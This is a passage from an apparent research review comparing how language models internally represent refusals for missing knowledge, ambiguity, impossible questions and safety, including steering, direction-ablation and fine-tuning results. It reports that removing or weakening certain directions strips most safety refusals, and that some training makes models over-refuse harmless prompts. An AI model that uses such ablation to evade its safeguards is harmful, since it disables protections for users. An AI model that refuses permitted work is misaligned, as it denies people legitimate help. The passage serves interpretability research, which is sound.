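For Llama 3 8B, whose similarity is 0.794, the formulas give 0.95 and 0.32. For the further-trained Gemma, whose similarity is 0.699, they give 0.92 and 0.39. These values are the ends of the reported ranges.

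Two unrelated directions have a cosine similarity of 0, for which the formulas give √0.5, or about 0.71, for both parts. A common part of 0.92 is therefore much weaker evidence of a shared signal than it sounds, because the common part would be about 0.71 even if the two kinds of refusal had nothing in common. The split restates the cosine similarity and adds no independent evidence.

### What the classifiers add

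The classifiers do add evidence, because they test how well the activations separate individual prompts. Besides the transfer test in the table, Son and colleagues trained one classifier to tell all refused prompts from all answerable ones, and another to tell knowledge refusals from safety refusals. They measured both by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a classifier scores a random prompt from the group it is supposed to detect higher than a random prompt from the other group. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

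The classifier trained to separate refused prompts from answerable ones scored about 0.45 higher than a version trained on shuffled labels. The classifier trained to separate knowledge refusals from safety refusals scored only about 0.11 higher than its shuffled version. If the shuffled versions scored about 0.5, as expected from guessing, the two classifiers scored roughly 0.95 and 0.61. The activations at the end of the prompt were therefore a very good indicator of whether a prompt was refused, but were much less informative about the reason.

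The transfer test also suggests an uneven overlap. Classifiers trained on safety prompts sorted 80% to 86% of knowledge prompts correctly, while those trained on knowledge prompts sorted 58% to 63% of safety prompts correctly. The gap appeared in the early layers and persisted through the rest. Son and colleagues conclude that the safety direction contains more of the shared signal, while the knowledge direction contains more that is specific to missing knowledge.

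A simpler possibility is that both kinds of refusal share one signal but differ in its strength. A classifier needs a boundary as well as a direction, and a boundary that suits one group of prompts may be in the wrong place for another. Suppose the signal averages 0 for answerable prompts, 10 for knowledge refusals and 4 for safety refusals. A classifier trained on knowledge prompts would put its boundary around 5. It would then classify nearly all safety refusals as answerable, so it would be right about half the time on an even mix of safety refusals and answerable prompts. A classifier trained on safety prompts would put its boundary around 2, which would also separate knowledge refusals from answerable prompts.

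The table partly supports this explanation. Knowledge refusals were easier to detect than safety refusals in every model, which is what we would expect if the signal were stronger for missing knowledge. In six of the eight models, even the classifier trained on safety prompts did slightly better on knowledge prompts than on safety prompts. Measuring transfer by AUC, which doesn't depend on where the boundary is, would help decide between the two explanations. Under either explanation, the successful transfer from safety to knowledge is evidence that the two kinds of refusal have something in common.

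### Committing to a refusal, then specifying the grounds

Son and colleagues propose that a model refuses in two stages, which they call "commit-then-specify". The model first commits to refusing, through a mechanism that works the same way whether the reason is missing knowledge or safety. Later layers then specify the reason. This would explain why the two kinds of refusal sound so alike.

The idea of a late second stage comes from the part of the knowledge direction that is specific to knowledge refusals. The team computed this part in the last layer and measured how far each kind of refusal lay along it in every layer. Both values stayed near zero through most of the model, but in the final layers the value rose for knowledge refusals and fell for safety refusals.

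The method guarantees part of this pattern. By the formulas above, the specific parts for knowledge and safety are exact opposites, so the two kinds of refusal had to fall on opposite sides in the last layer. The timing is more informative, because the method didn't require values near zero in the earlier layers. The team also computed the specific part in other layers and again found the greatest separation late in the model. But they didn't scale the differences to a common length, and activations usually grow from layer to layer, so any difference between the two kinds would tend to look larger near the end.

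The words that the directions favor give some indication of what the second stage represents. Researchers can find these words by applying the model's final step, which normally turns an activation into a score for each possible next word, to a direction instead. In the further-trained Llama, the common direction favored words such as "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separated knowledge-related words such as "based" and "presently" from safety-related words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

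The evidence for an early first stage is more mixed. The two directions are most similar between a quarter and a half of the way through the model. However, the team found that the attention heads (components that carry information between words) that contributed most to the common direction were mainly in the last fifth of the layers in Llama and Qwen. Gemma was the only model where they were spread across the middle and late layers. Nguyen and colleagues' work on unanswerable questions also fits poorly with an early commitment, because the push toward refusing in the models they studied came mostly after about 80% of the layers, though their questions were of a different kind.

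Steering the models with either direction made them refuse more of the answerable prompts. The effect was large in the further-trained Llama, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma. In the team's worked example, adding only the knowledge-specific part led the model to talk about what it didn't know, and adding the safety-specific part led it to talk about safety. Itai and colleagues point out that they only added directions to prompts the models would have answered, so the experiments show that either direction can cause a refusal, but not that ordinary refusals depend on it.

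### A study that found almost no overlap

If the two kinds of refusal share a first stage, interfering with one should affect the other. In a workshop paper, *Two Refusals or One?* (2026), Aaliyan weakened safety refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and found no clear effect on knowledge refusals. The share of harmful requests that the model refused fell from 98% to 16%, while its refusals of questions beyond its knowledge went from 82% to 88%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

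The directions were also much further apart than in Son and colleagues' experiments, although Aaliyan computed them in much the same way. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.049 over all the layers and never exceeded 0.183. Shorter checks on two other models gave similarities of −0.039 for Qwen3 8B and 0.123 for Gemma 2 9B. The two directions were also strongest at different layers. Numerical noise doesn't seem to explain these results, because both directions hardly changed when Aaliyan stored the Llama model's numbers at much lower precision.

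The behavioral test is the more convincing part of this study. Low similarity alone would be weak evidence, as Wollschläger and colleagues showed for safety refusals. But one kind of refusal fell by 82 percentage points and the other did not fall, which is hard to explain if both depend on the same signal.

In the reverse test, interfering with the knowledge direction had only a weak effect on knowledge refusals, even though a classifier could tell the two groups of knowledge prompts apart perfectly. The direction may therefore indicate that the model lacks an answer without causing it to decline. In that case, the low similarity is between a direction that controls safety refusals and one that doesn't control knowledge refusals. The direction that does control knowledge refusals could lie elsewhere, perhaps closer to the safety direction.

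*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports a similar separation in training. It compared the parameter update that would teach Qwen3-4B to abstain with the one that would teach it to refuse harmful requests, and found a cosine similarity of −0.03. The model refused 93.8% of harmful test prompts before the abstention training and 98.4% after it, so learning to abstain did not make it less safe. The similarity figure is less informative than the refusal rates, because the abstention update was also almost unrelated to one for solving problems correctly (0.05), and with so many parameters, most pairs of updates would probably look unrelated.

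### Questions that have no possible answer

A model might also have a signal that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, looked for this with structurally impossible questions, which can't have an answer because of a formal rule. One example is cot(−540°), which is undefined because the cotangent is the cosine divided by the sine, and the sine of −540° is zero. Another is the result of (1).startswith("1") in the programming language Python. The command checks how a piece of text begins, but 1 without quotation marks is a number, so Python reports an error. Models sometimes answered 0 to the first question and True to the second.

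These impossible questions differ from the ones that lead to knowledge refusals because neither a better model nor a web search could supply the missing value. In Wen and colleagues' scheme, the cause therefore lies in the query. Du and Hu also distinguish impossible questions from questions with false premises and questions whose answer is missing from a given text. Results on impossible questions apply to knowledge refusals only by analogy, but anyone can check from the rules alone whether an answer exists.

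The researchers wrote 800 pairs of mathematics questions and 800 pairs of programming questions. Only one question in each pair had an answer, and prompt length didn't predict which one. They tested 11 models with between 1.7 billion and 70 billion parameters. To isolate the signal, they first removed from the activations the main differences among answerable prompts, such as topic and phrasing. They then subtracted the average activation for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones.

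The resulting direction separated impossible questions from answerable ones with an average AUC of 0.939, meaning that in a pair with one of each, the impossible question scored higher about 94% of the time. The AUC ranged from 0.841, for a small model on programming questions, to 0.993, for Qwen3-32B on mathematics. The activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

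Du and Hu examined how four of the models replied to about 50 impossible questions of each type. In roughly half of the usable replies (202 of 386), the model gave an ordinary answer. In the rest, it noted the problem, for example by calling the value undefined. No reply was an explicit refusal such as "I cannot answer".

The models might answer impossible questions because they lack the information that the questions are impossible, or because they have it but don't use it to decline to answer. Du and Hu argue for the second explanation and call the problem a failure of "routing". In their view, safety training gave the models a mechanism for refusing, but that mechanism responds to a different signal. They support this by reporting that the impossibility direction and the safety direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.087.

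They also tested whether the impossibility signal could affect what a model writes. In Mistral 7B, adding the signal made the model describe some answerable questions as invalid, and subtracting it made the model answer impossible questions that it had previously called faulty. These effects were 33 to 44 percentage points larger than those of a random direction. The other three models gave less consistent results, and strong steering often garbled their text. Even when steering worked, it almost never produced standard refusal phrases like "I cannot".

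Finally, the researchers compared six models before and after post-training. The similarity between the two directions was already low beforehand and rose by only 0.037 on average. They conclude that the signals were separate before post-training and stayed separate after it.

The argument has several weak points, starting with the word "recognition". Across eight models, the signal was nearly perfect for division by zero, with an AUC of 0.97 to 1.00, but the AUC was only 0.67 to 0.87 for undefined trigonometric values like cot(−540°) and ranged from 0.55 to 0.96 for matrices that have no inverse. Division by zero is easy to spot at a glance, while seeing the fault in the other two takes some calculation. The signal may therefore reflect familiar signs of an impossible question more than an understanding that no answer exists. Some models may have answered the cotangent question because they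 didn't detect the problem.

The low similarity also depends on the removal step. Without it, the average rose from 0.087 to 0.240, and the similarity for Gemma 3 4B on programming questions reached 0.781. Du and Hu attribute about four fifths of the larger figure to features such as topic and format. This is plausible, but answerable questions can also differ in how confident the model is about them, so the removal step may have discarded some of the information that impossible questions share with other reasons for refusing.

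Another problem is that the safety direction comes from comparing harmful and harmless prompts. Impossible arithmetic would probably look different from a request for a weapon even if the model refused both. The comparison before and after post-training has the same problem. In addition, one of its six models, Llama 3.1 70B, refused too few harmful prompts before post-training for the researchers to confirm that its safety direction was linked to refusing. Du and Hu address part of the problem with differing prompts by computing another direction from impossible questions alone, comparing those where the model noted the problem with those where it answered anyway. This direction had a similarity of about 0.40 with the impossibility signal and 0.08 with the safety direction, so models didn't seem to be using the safety direction when they correctly noted that a question was impossible.

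It is also unclear whether impossible questions should trigger the same mechanism as harmful ones. "The cotangent of −540° is undefined" is the correct reply, and it tells the user more than a refusal would. A model that reacted to impossible questions as it does to harmful ones might apologize and decline to help. About half the replies ignored the problem, which is a fault, but the remedy would be to connect the signal to a correction rather than to the safety refusal mechanism.

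### Distinct directions that still affect each other

The most recent comparison, from November 2026, falls between these results. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, used three kinds of unanswerable question: those whose answer is missing from a given text, mathematics problems with no solution, and questions with false premises. They computed a direction for each kind and extracted what the three had in common. The cosine similarity between this shared abstention direction and a safety direction ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 across models.

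Steering with the two directions produced different kinds of reply. One test question asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (the answer is Cleopatra). With the abstention direction added, Llama 3.1 8B replied that there was no record of such a person. With the safety direction added, it replied, "I can't provide information on that." Gemma 3 12B called it a trick question under the abstention direction and cited sexually suggestive content under the safety direction. Across the three main models, at least 87% of replies under the abstention direction gave reasons related to knowledge or a faulty question, while at least 96% under the safety direction used the language of safety refusals.

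These findings support the view that the signals are separate. But when Lim and colleagues weakened the abstention direction, all three models also began to answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, even though the researchers had computed that direction without any harmful prompts. The overlap between the two directions explained part of this effect in two of the models, but no detectable part in Llama. The researchers call the two kinds of refusal "distinct but not interventionally independent", meaning that changing one can alter the other.

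The abstention direction may, however, represent a general reluctance to answer, which would affect safety refusals too. Adding it also made the models hold back in open-ended conversation, where they weren't missing any knowledge. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They found different directions for different categories of refusal, but steering along any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mainly changed how it refused.

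The experiments on behavior could both be right if the influence runs only one way. Aaliyan weakened safety refusals and found knowledge refusals intact, while Lim and colleagues weakened abstention and found safety refusals damaged. A one-way influence can't explain the disagreement over cosine similarity, because that measure is the same whichever direction comes first. In Llama 3.1 8B, Lim and colleagues measured at least 0.25, and Aaliyan found no layer above 0.183. The conflict is sharpest for Gemma 2 9B. Son and colleagues report a similarity of 0.71, which suggests that knowledge and safety refusals largely share a direction, while Aaliyan reports 0.12, which suggests that they hardly share one. The two studies used different prompts and compared different layers, but both measured the overlap between the two kinds of refusal.

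## All three causes compared inside the model

Studies that cover only knowledge and safety refusals can't show how ambiguity relates to either. In November 2026, Itai and colleagues used one method to compute a direction for each of the three causes in the same model. The directions overlapped slightly, but far less than the knowledge and safety directions that Son and colleagues compared.

### Changing one part of the prompt

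Kimi-K3, a large open model, made the matched pairs by changing one part of prompts from existing collections:

- For ambiguity, it took clear questions from AmbigQA and either removed the detail that made them clear or swapped the topic for a name that several well-known things share.
- For missing knowledge, it took questions that people had typed into Google and replaced a real name with an invented one.
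- For safety, it took harmful instructions from AdvBench and replaced the action and its object with harmless ones.

Kimi-K3 also checked its own work. This check and some automatic rules removed about a quarter of the knowledge and safety pairs but only one of the 1,200 ambiguity pairs, so the check may have been too lenient about ambiguity.

Itai and colleagues computed each direction from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others. They sorted the prompts by what the model should do, so a question could count as one to refuse even if the model always answered it.

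Most of the experiments used Qwen3-4B in the mode where it reasons in writing before it answers. The team steered it by adding a multiple of one direction to the activation:

*x*′(*q*) = *x*(*q*) + *m* *d*/|*d*|

A positive *m* pushes the model toward refusing, and a negative *m* pushes it away from refusing. Dividing by |*d*| gives every direction a length of 1, so the same *m* gives an equally strong push in each. Without this step, the same *m* would push harder along the safety direction, which is longer than the other two from the middle layers on.

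Each direction changed refusals of its own kind, mainly in the middle layers. Adding the ambiguity or knowledge direction made the model refuse more of the questions it should refuse. Adding the safety direction could not increase refusals of harmful test prompts because the model already refused all of them. Adding any of the three also increased refusals of the answerable partners, and subtracting any of them reduced refusals of its own kind. Random directions of the same length had no systematic effect. The results were nearly the same when the model answered without reasoning first.

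One test question asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, without saying which bill. Qwen3-4B first answered that Senator Robert Dole had introduced it in 1940, but Dole was a teenager then. With the ambiguity direction added, the model noted in its reasoning that there were several pieces of legislation and asked which one the user meant.

### Effects on the other causes

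The ambiguity direction also affected knowledge refusals but left safety refusals almost unchanged. The knowledge and safety directions each affected all three kinds of refusal.

In one example, Qwen3-4B was asked who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, which has no such character. It originally answered that it didn't recall anyone of that name. After the safety direction was subtracted, it answered that the part was played by Emily Lacey, an actress who doesn't exist, and wrote in its reasoning that it had verified this. The question is harmless, so subtracting a direction that represented only danger should not have changed the answer.

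Subtracting the ambiguity direction had a similar effect on a question about Pineworth, an invented country. The model had correctly answered that Pineworth wasn't real, but after the subtraction it named the novelist Stephen R. Donaldson as the author of Pineworth's national anthem.

A third example raises a doubt about how to count these effects. The question "Who is the editor of the Canberra Times?" belongs to the ambiguous set because it doesn't specify a date. Qwen3-4B declined to answer it, but the only reason it gave was that it had no up-to-date information. With the knowledge direction subtracted, it made up an editor. Itai and colleagues present this as knowledge steering that affects an ambiguous question. But the original reply appears to be a knowledge refusal, so the knowledge direction may have affected only the kind of refusal it was meant to affect. The judge model recorded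 only whether a reply withheld an answer, so the study can't show how many refusals in the ambiguous set were also due to missing knowledge.

The unevenness could have a simpler explanation than one-way links between the causes. Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal score is above 5. If an ambiguous question scores 6 and a harmful request scores 20, lowering both scores by 3 changes only the reply to the ambiguous question. The ambiguity direction might fail to affect safety refusals because harmful requests score so far above the threshold. Pushing the model harder along that direction could test this, as long as it didn't also garble the model's writing.

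Lim and colleagues provide further evidence that directions computed from other prompts can increase refusals of ambiguous questions. They computed their abstention direction without a set of ambiguous questions. Adding it raised the refusal rate on subjective, ambiguous and time-dependent questions from at most 44% to between 88% and 98%. However, it also made the models refuse about nine in ten ordinary trivia questions, which again suggests a general reluctance to answer.

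### How similar the three directions are

For each cause, Itai and colleagues took the direction from the layer where steering had the largest effect and compared the three:

| Directions compared | Cosine similarity | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and safety | 0.190 | 79° |
| Ambiguity and knowledge | 0.163 | 81° |
| Ambiguity and safety | 0.092 | 85° |

Random directions had a cosine similarity of about 0 ± 0.02 to the computed ones, so chance alone is unlikely to explain any of these values. The team's conclusion that the directions share a common component is fair, but the component is small. The square of the cosine gives the proportion of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, and for knowledge and safety it is less than 4%.

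Random directions are also a weak baseline, since they share no features of real prompts. A stricter test would compare each direction with one computed from an unrelated contrast, such as sports questions versus music questions.

The measured similarities could also be too low because the three directions come from different layers, up to three layers apart. Each layer adds to the activation it receives, so directions from nearby layers are comparable, but the same signal can shift a little between layers. Comparisons within a single layer gave similar results, with the knowledge and safety directions overlapping most in the middle layers. Toward the end of the model, the ambiguity direction became more similar to the knowledge direction and less similar to the safety direction.

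Second, a direction computed from 64 pairs contains some noise. Suppose two independent estimates of the direction *u* have a cosine similarity of *r*ᵤ, and two of the direction *v* have a similarity of *r*ᵥ. Then, approximately,

measured similarity = true similarity × √(*r*ᵤ*r*ᵥ)

If two estimates of the ambiguity direction had a similarity of only 0.5, and two estimates of the knowledge direction had a similarity of 0.8, a true similarity of 0.26 between the two directions would be measured as 0.16. Itai and colleagues don't report how closely repeated estimates of each direction agree.

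Noise is a particular concern for ambiguity because the activations for ambiguous questions and their clear partners were hard to tell apart. Itai and colleagues measured this with the Fisher discriminant ratio, which compares the gap between two groups' averages with the spread inside each group. In the middle layers, the ratio rose to 2.65 for safety and 1.15 for knowledge, but hardly rose for ambiguity. This is probably because an invented name or a harmful act changes what a prompt is about, while leaving out "2006" barely does. Zhang and colleagues' probes did separate ambiguous questions from clear ones, but those probes used the whole question, while Itai and colleagues used only the activation at the end of the prompt.

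### Eleven categories of refusal

Joad and colleagues divided refusals more finely, into eleven categories from four datasets, but none of the categories isolates missing knowledge. Six concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, crime, and professional advice that a model isn't qualified to give. Two concern the model's limits, with prompts such as a request to transcribe a recording or a question about its childhood. Two more cover incomplete requests and questions with no determinate answer. The paper calls the eleventh over-refusal, although according to its appendix, the refused examples in that category are XSTest's unsafe prompts.

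For each category, the team took the model's average activation on 32 prompts it refused and subtracted its average activation on 32 harmless prompts it answered. They used three older chat models and reported the similarities between categories for one of them, Gemma 2 9B. These were typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Repeated estimates for the same category had a similarity of at least 0.95, so noise hardly affects these figures.

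The directions formed two clusters. One contained the safety categories and the XSTest direction, and within it hate speech and crime had a similarity of 0.92. The other contained incomplete requests, indeterminate questions and the two categories about the model's limits. Underspecified requests were therefore closer to requests beyond the model's abilities than to unsafe ones. This fits Itai and colleagues' finding that ambiguity overlaps more with knowledge than with safety.

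The exact values are less informative, because ten of the eleven categories used the same collection of harmless prompts. If the averages for two kinds of refused prompt and the average for the harmless prompts were equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The arrows from the harmless average to the other two would meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5. Two kinds of refusal with nothing in common could therefore have a similarity of 0.5 just because they share a baseline. Joad and colleagues' typical values are close to 0.5, so the categories may be even more distinct than the paper suggests.

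The paper's figures support this explanation. The table compares the direction for incomplete requests in the CoCoNot dataset with safety directions from several sources.

| Source of the refused safety prompts | Source of the harmless prompts | Similarity to incomplete requests |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | WildGuardMix | 0.55 |
| SORRY-Bench (four categories) | WildGuardMix | 0.38 to 0.47 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 0.13 |
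| XSTest | XSTest | −0.06 |

The direction for incomplete requests contains whatever distinguishes CoCoNot's prompts from WildGuardMix's, such as their length and style. The CoCoNot safety direction in the first row contains the same difference, which makes the two directions look alike. In the third row, the harmful and harmless prompts come from one dataset, so its style cancels out and most of the similarity disappears. The safety prompts also differ in content from row to row, which could also affect the similarity. Depending on whether a reader sees only the first row or only the last, safety refusals and refusals of incomplete requests would seem closely related or not related at all.

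### Steering at full strength and below

Joad and colleagues also added each direction to the activations while the models answered harmful and harmless prompts. They chose the prompts so that the model normally refused half of each set, and both refusal rates would start at 50%. In Gemma, at the strength the paper reports, adding any one of the eleven directions raised both rates to at least 92%. The paper therefore compares the directions to a single control knob.

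However, when a model refuses nearly everything, differences between the directions can't be seen. An appendix gives results for weaker steering in Gemma. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts the model refused, with the lowest and highest figures for each cluster.

| Strength, as a share of the full strength | Safety cluster | Other cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56 to 82 | 38 to 40 |
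| 60% | 96 to 100 | 47 to 71 |
| 100% | 98 to 100 | 88 to 97 |

At 60% strength, the safety directions made the model refuse almost every harmless prompt, while the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse fewer than half. Full strength therefore makes the directions look more alike than they are, and the paper's appendix acknowledges that the curves can be told apart at moderate strength.

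The single-knob idea could still be right. If all the directions worked through one common direction *c*, adding a length *m* of direction *d* would move the activation along *c* by *m* cos(*d*, *c*). A direction half as similar to *c* would need twice the strength to have the same effect, and this might explain all the differences in the table. At a tenth of full strength, Gemma refused only 20% to 29% of the harmless prompts, well below the 50% it should have started from, even though steering toward refusal shouldn't lower the rate. The starting rates may have been different in this test, so comparing directions at the same strength is safer than comparing them with the unsteered model.

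Steering with the direction for incomplete requests did not increase refusals in Qwen 7B, which refused 50% of harmful prompts and 47% of harmless ones. In Llama 3 8B, the same direction raised the rates only to 65% and 70%, while most other directions produced rates above 90%.

The choice of direction also changed the wording of refusals, most clearly in Gemma. The team steered Gemma on harmful prompts that it already refused and had a language model classify the reasons it gave. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of the refusals treated the request as unclear, while with the direction for unsupported requests, all of them cited the model's limits. A model steered with the direction for incomplete requests said that it couldn't understand the question when asked how to steal money from an old lady. Llama's refusals followed the directions less closely, and it often still cited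 safety when steered with the directions for the model's limits. Each figure is based on only 25 prompts.

To explain why different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break Gemma's activations into features. For each category, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered ones, and kept the top 1,000. At each layer they examined, about 880 to 890 features were on all eleven lists, which they interpret as a shared core. This overlap is surprising because the categories' directions can be nearly unrelated. But most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given prompt. If fewer than 1,000 features distinguished refused from answered prompts, ties would fill the rest of each list, and the lists could overlap for reasons unrelated to refusal. Overlap among shorter lists would be stronger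 evidence of a shared core.

### Removing a direction

Joad and colleagues also removed directions from the activations to see whether ordinary refusals depend on those directions. The paper's main text is inconsistent with its detailed results on this experiment.

According to the main text, removing the safety direction eliminates most safety refusals but leaves 30% to 50% of those in the other cluster. In the detailed results for Gemma, the model still refused at most 15% of the prompts in each safety category, but 34% to 45% of the incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported and personal ones. The paper infers that those refusals involve something besides the safety direction.

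Yet in the paper's summary table, removing the WildGuardMix safety direction eliminated only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, 12.5% of Qwen's and 14.1% of Llama's. The difference in test prompts can't explain the gap, because even on safety prompts alone the figure for Gemma was 2.5%. The larger effect presumably came from a different direction. The appendix describes one that the team computed from another selection of prompts in the same dataset, and removing it eliminated 96% of Gemma's safety refusals. "The safety direction" therefore refers to at least two directions with very different effects.

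The last row of the summary table has a similar problem. Its label describes a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories, and it lists 87.1% of refusals eliminated in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma. In the appendix, the mixtures eliminated only between 27% and 46% on average across the three models. The higher figures in the table match those for other directions in the appendix, and the direction that matches Qwen's figure used prompts from a single safety dataset.

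The paper cites the high figures as evidence that different refusals share a substantial common component, but the row is probably mislabeled, which weakens part of that argument. If a safety-only direction eliminated many kinds of refusal, that would still suggest some overlap, but it wouldn't show that mixing the categories isolates what they have in common. The results for the mixtures are weaker evidence of a shared component.

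### Why the reported similarities differ

Six studies have compared safety refusals with another kind of refusal. The table lists their cosine similarities from highest to lowest. The figures for Joad and colleagues leave out XSTest.

| Study | Compared with safety | Prompts | Layer | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Missing knowledge | Matched sets that the six main models refused or answered as intended | Where the similarity was highest | 0.70 to 0.79 |
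| Lim and colleagues | Unanswerable questions | Labeled questions; harmful and harmless prompts from other datasets | One per model | 0.25 to 0.68 |
| Joad and colleagues | Incomplete requests | Prompts that the model refused; one shared harmless collection | One | 0.13 to 0.55 |
| Du and Hu | Impossible questions | Labeled pairs; separate harmful and harmless prompts | One per model | 0.24 on average, 0.09 after removing shared features |
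| Itai and colleagues | Missing knowledge; ambiguity | Matched pairs, chosen by label | Where steering worked best | 0.19; 0.09 |
| Aaliyan | Missing knowledge | Contrasting pairs | Average of all layers | 0.05 |

No study has tested why its figures differ from the others', so the explanations below are inferences from the studies' designs.

The choice of layer matters too little to explain the main conflict. Son and colleagues report the similarity at their most favorable layer, but Aaliyan's main model had a far lower similarity even at its most favorable layer. Differences between models can't explain the conflict either, because the two studies also disagree about Gemma 2 9B. The model does have some effect, since Lim and colleagues used the same prompts in three models and got similarities from 0.25 to 0.68.

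Joad and colleagues compared different kinds of refusal with a shared collection of harmless prompts, which probably raised the similarities they found. This can't have raised the similarities in Son and colleagues' results, because they paired each kind of refusal with its own answerable prompts.

Another possible explanation is shared format, which Du and Hu thought accounted for most of their higher figure. Using matched pairs should already remove most of this effect, but not when the same change appears in both pairs, such as swapping people for institutions.

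The way researchers select prompts could have a larger effect. Let *r* now stand for a signal that appears whenever the model is about to refuse, for any reason, and let *a* and *s* be signals specific to ambiguity and safety. Suppose that the three are unrelated, and that the model refuses every harmful prompt but only a proportion *p* of the ambiguous ones. If it answers all their partners, the ambiguity direction is *p r* + *a*, the safety direction is *r* + *s*, and their similarity is

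cos = *p*|*r*|² / (√(*p*²|*r*|² + |*a*|²) × √(|*r*|² + |*s*|²))

If |*r*| = 2 and |*a*| = |*s*| = 1, the similarity is 0.8 when the model refuses all the ambiguous prompts. It falls to 0.18 when the model refuses only a tenth of them, although nothing inside the model has changed. In the second case, researchers would report a high similarity if they kept only the prompts that the model refuses, but a low one if they selected prompts by label.

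This could explain much of the gap between the results of Son and colleagues and those of Itai and colleagues, especially for ambiguity. Models usually answer ambiguous questions, as Su and Cardie found, so the ambiguity direction may mostly represent a feature of the question and contain little of the decision to refuse. But this doesn't explain Aaliyan's result. That model refused 82% of the questions beyond its knowledge and 98% of the harmful requests. If it refused the prompts behind the two directions at similar rates, the same calculation predicts about 0.76, far above 0.05.

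The remaining explanation for the conflict between Son and colleagues and Aaliyan, which also seems the most likely, is that their knowledge questions differed in content. Son and colleagues wrote theirs on the same sensitive topics as their safety prompts, so the models may have refused some of them as suspicious. "Unanswerable" also covers quite different problems. Lim and colleagues found similarities of only 0.24 to 0.57 between their directions for missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics and false premises. Two studies that use different knowledge questions could therefore get different answers about safety.

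An experiment that needs fairly little compute could settle the question: run both studies' prompts through Gemma 2 9B, compute a knowledge direction and a safety direction from each set, and compare all four directions at every layer. If Son and colleagues' knowledge direction resembled both safety directions, and Aaliyan's knowledge direction resembled neither, the sensitive topics would be the likely cause. If Son and colleagues' two directions resembled each other but not Aaliyan's safety direction, the cause would more likely be the format their prompts share.

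For ambiguity, the experiment should test how the choice of questions affects the result. Researchers could collect ambiguous questions, some of which a model refuses and some of which it answers. They could then compute one direction from all of these questions and another from only the refused ones, each time subtracting the average for the clear partners. If the second direction were much more similar to the safety direction than the first, choosing questions by their label rather than by whether the model refused them would explain at least part of the low figure.

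Both experiments should include steering, because cosine similarity doesn't reliably predict how changing one kind of refusal affects another. In Lim and colleagues' tests, weakening the abstention direction didn't consistently impair safety refusals most in the models with the most similar directions.

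## How training for one kind of refusal affects the others

Steering affects a model only while it generates text, whereas training changes its weights. Training a model to admit ignorance might also make it refuse more harmful requests, or more harmless ones. We can't tell whether this happens from the directions inside the model alone. A better test is to train a model for one kind of refusal and count how often it makes the other kinds.

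### Training for one purpose at a time

Son and colleagues did this while preparing the further-trained models for their study of shared signals. They made several versions of the study's three models from 2024. They trained one version only for knowledge refusals, with the CRaFT method, and another only for safety refusals, with the FalseReject dataset, which also aims to prevent over-refusal. The table gives the results in percent. The trivia questions come from TriviaQA, the harmful requests from AdvBench and the harmless lookalikes from XSTest.

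| Model | Training | Trivia: correct | Trivia: wrong | Trivia: refused | Harmful requests refused | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 63 | 20 | 17 | 21 | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B | Knowledge only | 52 | 9 | 40 | 31 | 60 |
| Llama 3 8B | Safety only | 49 | 19 | 32 | 65 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 45 | 30 | 25 | 12 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Knowledge only | 44 | 11 | 45 | 24 | 55 |
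| Qwen2.5 7B | Safety only | 39 | 21 | 40 | 55 | 20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Original | 68 | 20 | 12 | 57 | 83 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Knowledge only | 53 | 9 | 37 | 70 | 69 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Safety only | 45 | 13 | 42 | 70 | 80 |

Safety training made all three models refuse more harmless trivia questions, by 15 to 30 percentage points. In Llama, correct answers fell by 15 points and wrong answers by less than one, so nearly all the new refusals replaced correct answers. Safety training therefore didn't make Llama better at choosing which questions to refuse. Knowledge training reduced Llama's correct and wrong answers by about 11 points each. In Qwen, safety training reduced wrong answers more than correct ones.

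Knowledge training also raised refusals of harmful requests by 10 to 13 percentage points in each model. But refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose from 26% to 60% in Llama and from 35% to 55% in Qwen, and fell only in Gemma.

Some of the figures for the original models are hard to believe. The original Llama supposedly refused only 21% of the AdvBench requests, yet *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) reports that it gave unsafe replies to fewer than 1% of them. Safe replies that aren't refusals seem unlikely to explain so large a gap. The original Gemma also refused more of XSTest's harmless prompts (83%) than of its unsafe ones (78%). The changes between versions are probably more reliable than the figures themselves, since the same judge model labeled every version's replies.

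### Which to teach first

Son and colleagues also taught models both kinds of refusal, one after the other in either order, or together in one shuffled mixture. They tested general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Training | MMLU correct | GSM8K correct | Trivia correct | Harmful requests refused | Harmless lookalikes refused |
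|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 63 | 66 | 63 | 21 | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B | Knowledge, then safety | 62 | 67 | 57 | 69 | 15 |
| Llama 3 8B | Safety, then knowledge | 47 | 35 | 42 | 95 | 75 |
| Llama 3 8B | Mixture | 55 | 52 | 38 | 71 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 69 | 63 | 45 | 12 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Knowledge, then safety | 70 | 70 | 45 | 64 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Safety, then knowledge | 61 | 60 | 41 | 95 | 66 |
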